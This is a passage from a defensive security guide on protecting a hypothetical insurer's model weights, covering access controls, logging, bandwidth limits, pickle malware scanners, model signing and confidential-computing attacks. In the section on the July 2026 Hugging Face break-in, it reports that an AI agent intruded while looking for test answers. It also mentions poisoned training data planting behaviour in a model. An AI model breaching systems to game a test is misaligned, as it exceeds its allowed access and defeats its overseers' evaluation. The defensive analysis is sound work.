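By default, a cloud storage service accepts requests from anywhere on the internet if the caller has a valid credential. A private endpoint gives the service an address inside the customer's network. The customer can then set a rule on the bucket that refuses requests arriving by any other route, so a thief who steals the serving program's credential can't use it to read the bucket from outside the network.

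A thief who has taken over a serving machine is already inside the network, so Larkfield also needs to control where data can go. Blocking connections to unknown internet addresses is not enough, because a simple firewall may not be able to tell an attacker's storage bucket from the company's when both belong to the same storage service. Google Cloud describes a group that copied data from victims' Snowflake databases directly into its own Amazon storage buckets. Larkfield's endpoint should therefore list the buckets that machines may reach through it. Google's version of this control, VPC Service Controls, draws a boundary around a set of cloud services and blocks unauthorised calls that would carry data out, even from an application that an attacker has taken over.

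Checking addresses also does little to reveal intent once an attacker is inside. In an attack reported by SiliconANGLE, criminals broke into an organisation's cloud and used AI agents there to collect thousands of credentials. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate.

Private endpoints cause some inconvenience. An engineer working from home has to connect through the company network, and an outside build service can't upload a release without a route into that network. Larkfield can run the release process on a machine inside its own network, which avoids opening the bucket to the build service's addresses.

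### Time-limited access for people

Sometimes an engineer does need the file, for example to find out why version 8 won't load. A standing permission would let her account read the model for all 730 hours of an average month, though she might need it for only four. With time-limited access, she requests permission for version 8 and gives a reason. A colleague approves the request, and the permission expires four hours later. Someone who stole her login at a random moment that month would have about a 1 in 180 chance of finding the permission active.

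A thief who has taken over an employee's account could use it to request access, so the colleague who approves the request should first confirm it with her through another channel. Voice-based deception, such as calls from people posing as employees or IT staff, accounted for 17% of the cases in Google Cloud's figures. In some of them, attackers persuaded the help desk to reset an employee's login. Google recommends physical security keys or passkeys, which a fake login page can't capture. It also recommends a video call or a second manager's approval before the help desk changes anyone's login settings.

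Requiring a second person's approval also makes it harder for insiders to misuse their access, and RAND includes this requirement in its third security level. Malicious insiders were behind 7% of Mandiant's cases. Criminals had paid some outside contractors for access to the companies those contractors served.

A thief with a fast connection could copy the model in far less than four hours, so Larkfield should still monitor activity during the approved period. Any files she downloads will remain after her permission expires, so she should work on a temporary machine that Larkfield destroys afterwards. If colleagues approve every request within seconds, the procedure will keep a record of requests but provide very little protection.

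Larkfield also needs an emergency account for times when the model is down and no approver answers. Using it should immediately alert several people, including someone outside the team that runs the model.

### Logging every read

The three big clouds log file reads only if the customer turns logging on, which usually costs extra.

| Cloud | What the customer must switch on | Something to watch for |
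|---|---|---|
| AWS | "Data events" for the bucket in CloudTrail, its logging service | Reads never appear in CloudTrail's standard event history |
| Google Cloud | Data Access logs for the storage service, including the type that covers reads | A bucket open to the public produces no audit logs |
| Microsoft Azure | A diagnostic setting that includes storage reads | Azure generates the entries but doesn't keep them without this setting |

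By default, AWS records when resources in an account are created, modified or deleted, but not when individual files are downloaded. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log downloads for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data, and its *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* explains that customers can choose which buckets to log. Google Cloud always logs administrative changes, but its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* lists the BigQuery database as the only product with data-access logs on by default. According to the security company Trend Micro, the DATA_READ log type covers reads of stored files. Azure doesn't log storage activity automatically, which the monitoring company Datadog attributes to cost. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* describes the setting that turns this logging on.

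A company that keeps the defaults may therefore have a record of an administrator granting someone access to the model but no record of the download. Because of the gap in Google's logs, if Larkfield accidentally made its bucket public, it would have no audit logs for the period when strangers could download from it. Larkfield should prohibit public buckets by policy and set an alert for any change that would create one.

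Logging a single bucket should cost little. If Larkfield's loading program requests each of the model's 2,087 chunks separately, a rollout to four servers produces 8,348 log entries, while a busy cloud application can produce millions a day. An alert should add up the bytes each identity has read, because one download can appear as one entry or as thousands.

The read log is more useful when compared with the KMS log. Google's logging settings are separate for each service, so Larkfield has to check that both logs are on. After a normal rollout, the same four machines appear in both. Someone who downloads the file without unwrapping its key may have got past only one barrier, and is worth catching before they get past the other. An unwrap request with no matching download may come from someone who already has the encrypted file.

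Google Cloud recommends alerts for unusual spikes in requests or outgoing data, because thieves often use legitimate credentials that don't trigger login alerts. Larkfield's model bucket is unusually easy to monitor, since almost all reads come from known machines at release time. Larkfield could set an alert for any read by an identity outside the access plan, and for any full download when no release or repair is under way. The logs should go to a separate account that the storage administrator can't change.

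### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

A limit on outgoing traffic makes a large file slow to steal. The time in seconds is the file's size in bytes, times eight, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. For Larkfield's model at 1 gigabit per second:

140,000,000,000 × 8 / 1,000,000,000 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

At 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours. The table also includes two smaller files that a thief might take instead: a compressed version of the model, which stores each number in 4 bits instead of 16, and a 500-megabyte fine-tuning adapter.

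| Outgoing limit | Full model, 140 GB | Compressed model, 35 GB | Adapter, 0.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 hours | 47 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 7.8 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3.2 days | 67 minutes |

The extra hours help only if someone stops the theft before the copy finishes. Suppose an alert goes off once a server has sent 5 gigabytes more than usual. At 10 megabits per second, that happens after 67 minutes, leaving about 30 hours to disconnect the server. At 1 gigabit per second, it happens after 40 seconds, leaving 18 minutes. If the theft starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody reads alerts at the weekend, the thief has the whole model by one o'clock on Sunday morning, even at 10 megabits per second. To keep the copy from finishing before nine on Monday, Larkfield would need a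 limit just under 5 megabits per second. Paying someone to be on call, or cutting the connection automatically, is probably easier.

Serving machines also have to load the model. With a limit of 10 megabits per second on that path, a replacement server would need 31 hours to load the file before it could answer requests. At 10 gigabits per second, loading takes under two minutes. Larkfield therefore needs a full-speed private endpoint between the bucket and the servers, with the limit applied to everything that leaves the private network.

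Such a limit is practical for Larkfield because its model produces short texts. A summary of a claims letter takes up perhaps 4 kilobytes with overhead, so 10 megabits per second is enough for about 300 summaries a second, far more than a claims department reads. The limit would be too low for a company whose model generates video. It would also be too low for one whose servers share their internet connection with backups or other large transfers, unless the company moved those elsewhere first.

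The limit has to apply to the servers' combined traffic. If each of Larkfield's four machines could send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controlled all four could send a quarter of the model from each and finish in under eight hours. The limit also has to cover every route out. A thief who can read the bucket directly from the internet bypasses the limited connection, so the private endpoint and its rule have to be in place first.

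Small files get almost no protection, because seven minutes is too short for a person to react to a stolen adapter. If an adapter were Larkfield's only secret file, the company would have to rely on permissions to protect it.

A patient thief can also copy data slowly enough to stay below any workable limit. Google Cloud describes a group linked to Iran that kept access to a victim's systems for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data. Spread evenly over two years, that is about 0.13 megabits per second. At that rate, copying Larkfield's model would take roughly 102 days. The extra 1.4 gigabytes a day might not trigger an alert on daily traffic. A running total per machine over several months would be more likely to reveal the theft, provided Larkfield keeps its logs that long.

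## Checking that a model file has not been replaced or altered

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading Larkfield's model, but it doesn't let the servers verify who made the model they are about to load. Anyone who can request a data key can encrypt a sabotaged model that passes every tag check. Larkfield's access plan restricts who can write to the bucket, but a model first passes through the public site that supplied the original model, the training disk and the release machine.

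### File formats that can run code

Many models are saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loading program carries out in order. Some of these instructions import a function from a Python library and call it. A legitimate file uses them to rebuild the model's data structures, but a malicious file can use them to run commands on the machine. These commands run while the file is loading, with the serving program's permissions.

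Safetensors, a newer format for model weights, contains no code to run. A header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers that the loader copies into memory. This protects the machine that loads the file, but an attacker can still change the numbers, and with them the model's answers. The format also doesn't cover other files that come with a model, such as a loading script or a list of software packages to install. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports 31 such lists among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face. Attackers also tamper with ordinary packages, as the LiteLLM case in a later section shows.

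Hugging Face and some other hubs (public sites for sharing models) scan uploads for malicious pickle files. Pradhan and colleagues built 3,000 malicious files designed to evade detection and tested five freely available tools on those files and 3,000 harmless models.

| Tool | How it judges a file | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for imports on a list of dangerous ones | 0 | 0 |
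| ModelScan | Looks for imports on a list of dangerous ones | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Refuses imports that are not on a safe list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |
| Fickling | Checks imports and analyses how data moves through the file | 3,000 | 2,834 |

The first two tools do better against ordinary malware than their zeros suggest. In the same study, PickleScan caught all six files from two older attacks. Fickling's perfect score is of little practical use because it also flags 94% of harmless models, so people will soon ignore its warnings. The restricted loader, which PyTorch turns on by default, missed 961 files, all of which work only if the victim also installs a package from the attacker.

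Earlier tests also found gaps. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load pickle files, attributes them to scanners' reliance on lists of forbidden functions, which attackers can get around. In one test in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), seven of nine malicious files passed four scanners, two of which Hugging Face runs on its site. Some hubs may not scan at all. Kaggle, Google's hub, does not publicly document any malware scanning of users' models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

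Larkfield should therefore accept only safetensors files and treat a clean scan as weak evidence that a file is safe. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, mentions a ban on pickle as one rule a company might set. If a model is available only in pickle, an engineer can convert it once, using the restricted loader on a machine with no credentials or network connection, and then wipe the machine.

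### From a hash to a signed manifest

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value called a hash. Changing one of the model's 70 billion parameters produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace a model can also replace a hash stored beside it, so Larkfield needs a digital signature. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

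Larkfield should sign one list of all the hashes, called a manifest. If it signed each file separately, an attacker could combine version 7's weights with version 5's tokenizer, and both signatures would be valid. For Larkfield, the procedure could work like this:

1. When training ends, the training job hashes the weights, configuration and tokenizer files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it.
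2. The training job stores the manifest and signature in a second bucket, which the release process can read but not change.
3. The release process checks the files against the manifest, then encrypts and uploads them.
4. After testing the model on old claims, an engineer approves it and enters the hash of its manifest in the servers' settings, with a colleague's agreement.
5. Each server downloads and decrypts the files and computes their hashes.
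6. The server checks the signer's identity, the approved manifest hash and every file hash, and looks for missing or extra files. If any check fails, it refuses to start the model.

CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. The access plan doesn't stop an intruder who hijacks the release process from uploading a sabotaged model, but with early signing the servers will reject it because the intruder can't produce the training job's signature. Hashing the files before encryption also keeps the manifest valid when Larkfield encrypts the same model again with a new data key.

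The server has to refuse to load a model even when the check fails to run properly. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can delete a signature kept there. If a missing signature only triggered a warning, the attacker could get past the check by deleting it. The drawback of refusing is that the same attacker can stop new servers from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this, and Larkfield should too, because its running servers would keep working.

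An attacker could substitute an older model that Larkfield also signed, perhaps one with a known fault, and its signature would still be valid. The approved manifest hash in step 4 and the version label on the data key each prevent this. If Larkfield wants to return to an older version, someone has to approve that version's hash again.

### The cost of checking 140 gigabytes

Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds to the download of a 140-gigabyte file, the size of Larkfield's model, on a rented Amazon machine. A plain download took 37 minutes. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Downloading the file and then reading it again to hash it took 57 minutes, 53% longer than the plain download. These times depend on the test machine's fairly slow disk, and they don't include checking the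 signature, which takes about the same time for a model of any size.

A check made only at download would miss any later change to the copy on a server's disk. CoSAI therefore advises checking again just before loading. The server has to read the file then anyway, so it can compute the hashes in the same pass and answer no requests until they match. Loading the file while hashing it is reasonably safe with safetensors, but a pickle file could run malicious code before the check finished.

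Kliukovkin's proposed design would build these checks into KServe, a widely used program for running models. The design was still under review in July 2026, and companies had to set up checks at the serving end by hand. Larkfield would have to add the check to its own loading program. An attacker who altered the serving image could remove the check, so Larkfield also needs to sign that image and have its hosting platform verify the signature before starting it.

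### Signing with a certificate that soon expires

Larkfield can use a standard manifest format instead of inventing its own. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released one called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in the model with its hash, has room for optional notes and carries one signature over the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing doesn't require repackaging the weights. OMS works with any model format.

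OMS supports ordinary private keys, but a company that signs with one has to protect it for years, and a thief could use it to sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, offers an alternative. The steps in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* would look like this at Larkfield:

- The training job sends Sigstore's certificate authority a token that proves its workload identity.
- The authority issues a certificate tied to that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
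- The training job signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log.
- Larkfield stores the certificate with the signature, along with proof that the log contains the entry. Servers can then verify the model long after the certificate has expired.

Larkfield can also use the log to find signatures it didn't authorise, such as one an insider made in the company's name, but only if someone at Larkfield monitors the log. Since everyone can consult the same log, a dishonest distributor can't secretly give one customer a different signed model from everyone else's. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for this reason. A company that doesn't want its signing activity in a public log can run a private Sigstore service.

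Servers must check that a signature comes from the exact identity they expect, because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own identity, and a rule that accepts any valid signature would accept an attacker's. Short-lived certificates don't help if an attacker controls the training job, because the job can request a genuine certificate whenever it runs.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and customers can verify them with its public certificate. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that automatically signs models at upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, which would help users spot an account posing as a well-known developer.

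IBM signs its Granite models, but *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls the feature experimental. Users verify versions up to 4.2 through a Sigstore identity and versions from 5.0 onwards through a certificate chain, so a deployer who automated the Sigstore check would have to rewrite it when upgrading to 5.0 or later. Red Hat also signs packaged Granite models, using its general product key and a different tool.

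### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that a particular identity signed these exact bytes. If somebody slipped false claims into Larkfield's training data to make the model favour certain garages, the training job would still sign the resulting model. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Testing on old claims may reveal planted behaviour, but only if the test set includes a case that triggers it.

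Many people run a compressed, or quantized, copy of a model, often made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. The person who made it can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can also put a valid signature on a sabotaged copy.

One way to check a quantized copy is to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results byte for byte. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized files on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything a third party needs to repeat the conversion under their protocol. The compiler settings were always missing, partly because the file format has no field for them.

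The files can sometimes be reproduced. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Accepting a copy that is only close to the original would be risky, because a small, targeted change got past their statistical test. If Larkfield wants the 35-gigabyte version of its model, it should make the copy itself from the signed original and sign the result.

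### When a model name changes hands

On a public hub, a model's address usually consists of an account name and a model name. If a developer deletes or renames an account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can publish a different model at the old address. A training program that requests the model by name will download the new one without an error.

Larkfield can prevent this by pinning an exact version. Many hubs give each version a long identifier computed from its contents. The new owner can't give different files the same identifier, so Larkfield's request fails if the pinned version is gone. A label such as "latest" or "v2" doesn't protect Larkfield in this way, because whoever controls the account can move it to other files. Checking what the label points to just before the download isn't enough, since, as Kliukovkin notes, the label can change between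 the check and the download.

Larkfield should also copy the pinned model and its manifest to its own storage, since the original may disappear along with the account. Pinning only guarantees that later downloads match the first one. If the first download was malicious, later ones will be too, so Larkfield should check the developer's signature before recording the version.

### Hugging Face after the July 2026 break-in

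The break-in at Hugging Face raised the question of whether the intruder had altered models that other companies download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and had verified that its own container images and published software packages were clean.

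The statement about the software is stronger than "no evidence of tampering", which depends on how thoroughly the company looked and what its logs recorded. The intruder's apparent aim makes tampering less likely. OpenAI's models were looking for answers to a test, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's later report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

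A deployer that had recorded a model's hashes before the break-in could download the model again and check its hashes against the recorded ones. A match would show that the file hadn't changed since then, whatever the intruder had accessed. A deployer without such a record could check a signature made with the developer's own key, which Hugging Face doesn't hold. A signature made by the hub itself, as in the Kaggle prototype, would be less reassuring after a break-in there, because an intruder who controlled the hub's login system could obtain valid certificates in other people's names.

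## Protecting a model while it runs

Larkfield's serving machines hold the weights in readable form, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. On a rented machine, the provider uses software called a hypervisor to divide one physical computer among several customers, and this software can normally read the weights. An intruder or dishonest administrator who controls the hypervisor could copy a server's memory without logging in to the server.

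Confidential computing aims to stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory. The processor encrypts the memory with keys the hypervisor never holds. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which software the machine has started. Larkfield can configure its KMS to release the model's data key only to a machine whose attestation lists the expected software.

### From start-up to readable weights

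*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, contains a reference design for protecting a model while it runs. The steps below combine that design with the Intel and NVIDIA hardware described in Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Before the first start, Larkfield builds its serving image, computes the image's hash and enters that hash in the KMS policy.

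1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine from the image, and the processor encrypts the machine's memory. The GPU, the accelerator that runs the model, starts in a protected mode of its own. The processor and GPU encrypt the traffic between them.
2. During start-up, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The resulting hashes are known as the measurement.
3. The loading program creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The hardware then signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the temporary public key. The signing key's certificate traces back to the chip maker. The GPU supplies a separate signed report.
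4. The program sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the model file inside protected memory and passes the weights to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The provider's ordinary software carries all this traffic but can't use it, because only the protected machine holds the private key that decrypts the KMS's reply.

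A thief who has stolen the serving program's credentials also needs a valid attestation, which his own computer can't normally produce. If an attacker alters the serving image to remove the signature check, the image's measurement changes and the KMS won't release the key to it.

This protects the four of the eleven copies of Larkfield's model that are in accelerator memory. If the servers cache only the encrypted file, a thief cannot read their four disk copies either. The training disk and the test machine still hold readable weights unless Larkfield runs those machines the same way.

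### Keeping the key policy tight

Anyone who can edit the KMS policy can bypass the hardware protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a company's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a bucket and grants himself permission to decrypt them. Larkfield should therefore require a second person's approval for every change to the policy.

When Larkfield retires a serving image because of a security flaw, it should immediately remove the image's measurement from the policy's approved list. If the measurement stays on the list, an attacker could start the old image, receive the data key and use the flaw to get at the weights. The policy should also reject machines started in debug mode, which lets an administrator inspect their memory.

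Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. That would be excessive for an insurer, since a server that failed at night would stay down until someone reconnected the KMS.

### Hiding the weights from the cloud provider

Larkfield built the serving image, so it knows what an approved measurement stands for, but it still has to decide who runs the KMS. The customer-managed key recommended in the section on encryption is kept in the provider's own KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider that runs the KMS could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. Confidential computing with the provider's KMS therefore protects against an intruder on the physical computer, but not against the provider acting as a whole.

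A company that wants to exclude the provider can run a key service on its own hardware or inside protected memory. It then has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly, and a mistake in checking them could let a malicious program pass. RAND's top two security levels require encryption keys that never leave protected memory. Larkfield isn't aiming for those levels, so it can keep the simpler arrangement.

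### Checking what a vendor runs

Larkfield also sends Portuguese letters to a vendor's model. Here it needs to protect the letters rather than any weights, so it wants to know that the vendor's server won't store the letters or pass them on. Larkfield's application can ask the server for an attestation, check it, and encrypt each letter so that only the attested machine can read it.

Some of the tools exist. Google Cloud offers matching client and server software that sets up such a connection. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working prototype that connects a laptop to a protected NVIDIA H100 GPU in the cloud. The model vendor Cohere says in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that a separate Intel service checks the attestations of its encrypted hosting product.

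However, a measurement is only a hash that shows which program the server started, and that program might still save every letter to a file. If the vendor just tells Larkfield which hash to expect, a match shows only that the server started the program the vendor chose. Someone outside the vendor has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it.

Reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same bytes, make that confirmation possible. The vendor publishes the code, and an outsider builds it and compares the resulting measurement with the one in the attestation. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the compiled program, the container and the final machine image. Where one isn't, analysts can use specialised tools to compare the finished program with its source, or an independent organisation can build and publish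 the program itself. If a vendor shows its code only to an auditor, customers have to trust the auditor, much as they do with the audit reports covered in a later section.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the code can be published without exposing the model. The protected program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, and the weights arrive separately in encrypted form. The loader should also be small, because each outside library it includes gives reviewers more to read and attackers another place to hide malicious code.

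Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) applies the idea to the company's own service. Most of the software that runs its Claude models changes often and stays outside the protected part. A small loader on a separate virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. Customers' text is also readable on the API server that receives requests, so a customer couldn't learn everywhere its text goes from the loader's attestation alone.

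Anthropic called this early research and did not promise a product. Some accelerators didn't support confidential computing, so Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. The review by its own engineers protects Anthropic against a rogue employee, but a customer has to take that review on trust. Anthropic was also exploring having other parties check the code and run their own key servers, which would give a customer like Larkfield much stronger evidence.

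### How much slower the model gets

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protected H100 GPUs produced 4 to 8% less text per second, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the newer H200. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss on a rented Google Cloud machine. They report 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, but they divide by the slower speed. The table gives the losses relative to normal speed, which are 15.0% and 17.5%.

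| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of output per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | Language models at various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
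| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Compressed Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched software, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model and workload | About 3% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, protected mode also lengthened the wait for the first word, which users notice, by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger. The larger model's throughput stopped improving at 0.84 requests a second with 32 requests in progress, compared with 1.01 requests a second with 40 in progress in normal mode.

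Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown on NVIDIA's B200 chips mainly to communication, since the GPU's arithmetic ran at almost full speed. Each time the processor sends the GPU a new piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the serving software sent about 185 pieces of work for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that records a whole sequence of GPU operations and submits it at once avoids most of this delay. In an artificial test, recording the full sequence cut the protected step from 2.41 times the normal duration to 1.04 times.

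The 34 to 39% loss had a different cause. The serving software normally copies each new token (a word or part of one) back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next. In protected mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch restored the overlap and removed nearly all of the loss.

When a model runs on several GPUs, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange. This reduces performance most when the input is long compared with the answer. On eight B200s, the performance loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but about 1% for answers of 2,048. Claims summaries are short, so Larkfield would do better to keep its model on one GPU. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, which fits the 140-gigabyte model and leaves about 43 gigabytes for working data.

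The test closest to Larkfield's case ran the 72-billion-parameter model on one B200, but with compressed weights. In ten further combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Asad and Grunseid also work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures. For a single H100, Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15 to 25% extra capacity. If Larkfield's four servers were fully busy, it would need a fifth server to provide that. It should run tests with its own letters before buying one.

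Loading the model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted link between processor and GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second in one test and 3.5 in another, against 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, Larkfield's model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about 3, which hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the confidential machine takes. Protecting training as well would slow that too, since training on eight B200s was 10 to 13% slower with protection.

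### The physical memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected memory. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard, so the attacker has to open the server. The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an attacker who can't read the data can still recognise when it repeats.

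The WireTap attack monitors the memory of servers with Intel SGX, a technology that protects individual programs. Its developers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to their contents. They recovered the key that signs SGX attestations using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

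Battering RAM uses a board costing less than 50 euros to redirect memory addresses, which gives the attacker read and write access to protected memory. The attack works on both Intel and AMD servers. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed it, and KU Leuven warns that data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace.

Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap team then extended its method to the newer DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Intel's and AMD's current technologies for protecting whole virtual machines, again for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The researchers changed the kernel so that the data they wanted would be stored on the memory module they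 were watching.

The researchers then recorded a processor signing an attestation on a machine with all of Intel's current security updates. To sign, the processor looks up entries in a table, and a secret number determines which ones. By matching the encrypted lookups to the encrypted table, the researchers worked out the number and from it the signing key. With the key, they could forge attestations for a computer with no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so a program could pass NVIDIA's check while it ran on an unprotected GPU. On an AMD server, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

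An attacker could defeat Larkfield's key policy by forging an attestation that his machine runs the approved serving image. The KMS would then send the data key to that machine. He could sign the forgery with a key extracted from a server he had bought himself, so guards at Larkfield's provider wouldn't stop him. He would still need the encrypted model file, the serving program's credentials and a network route to the KMS, so Larkfield should use attestation alongside its ordinary permission checks.

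The chip makers consider these attacks outside the protection their products promise. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it had already described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and wouldn't register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity feature on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

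According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no fix for TEE.fail. It also plans none for the address-redirecting technique in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But AMD has sometimes fixed flaws outside its stated limits. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it offers updates for a firmware flaw that also required physical access.

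The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider's physical security. Large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks, so a stranger is unlikely to get near a server's memory. These measures do little for a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, because the provider's own staff can open the servers. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure location or accepting only processors on an approved list. Intel says that owners can use the certificates involved in attestation to show which machines they control. If Larkfield's provider supports this, the KMS policy could reject a forged attestation signed with a key from somebody else's server.

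### Attacks that need only software

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that a malicious host can attack a confidential machine without physical access to the server. The host misconfigures the links inside an AMD processor during start-up, and can then read and change the machine's memory and forge its attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time. It weakens the case for confidential computing more than the physical attacks do, because the technology is supposed to protect against a malicious host.

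AMD did patch StackWarp, another flaw in its confidential machines, and told SecurityWeek that updates had been available since July 2025. Larkfield's key policy should therefore require current firmware as well as the right serving image, and Larkfield should raise the minimum firmware version whenever a relevant fix appears.

A host can also learn about a confidential machine's work without reading its memory. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a research tool that records which parts of memory an Intel confidential machine uses. These patterns may reveal something about a letter being processed, but they seem unlikely to let anyone copy a model's 70 billion parameters. AMD treats this kind of leak as known and out of scope, and leaves it to software developers to write programs whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets.

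### Which attackers it stops

The table assumes that Larkfield protects its four serving machines, keeps the master key in the provider's KMS and requires an attestation before the KMS releases the data key.

| Attacker | Can he still get the weights? |
|---|---|
| A thief who uses the serving program's stolen credentials on his own computer | No, unless he can also forge an attestation |
| An intruder who controls the hypervisor | Usually not, if the firmware is current. Attacks like Fabricked are the exception |
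| A provider's administrator working remotely | Usually not, unless she can also bypass the KMS policy |
| A technician who can open the server | Yes, with the right equipment and skill |
| A Larkfield administrator who can change the key policy alone | Yes |
| An attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving program | Yes, because he is already inside the protected machine |
| An intruder on the training or test machine | Yes |

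RAND introduces confidential computing at its fourth security level, above the one Larkfield chose. Even so, the top row covers a common kind of attack, and the extortion gang Larkfield faces is more likely to steal a credential than to take over a hypervisor. If the provider offers confidential machines with suitable GPUs and Larkfield's own tests show a small slowdown, requiring attestation before releasing the key is worth adding. Larkfield should first finish the cheaper work of limiting who can read the training disk, the test machine and the key policy.

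## Storing API keys, and replacing them with short-lived credentials

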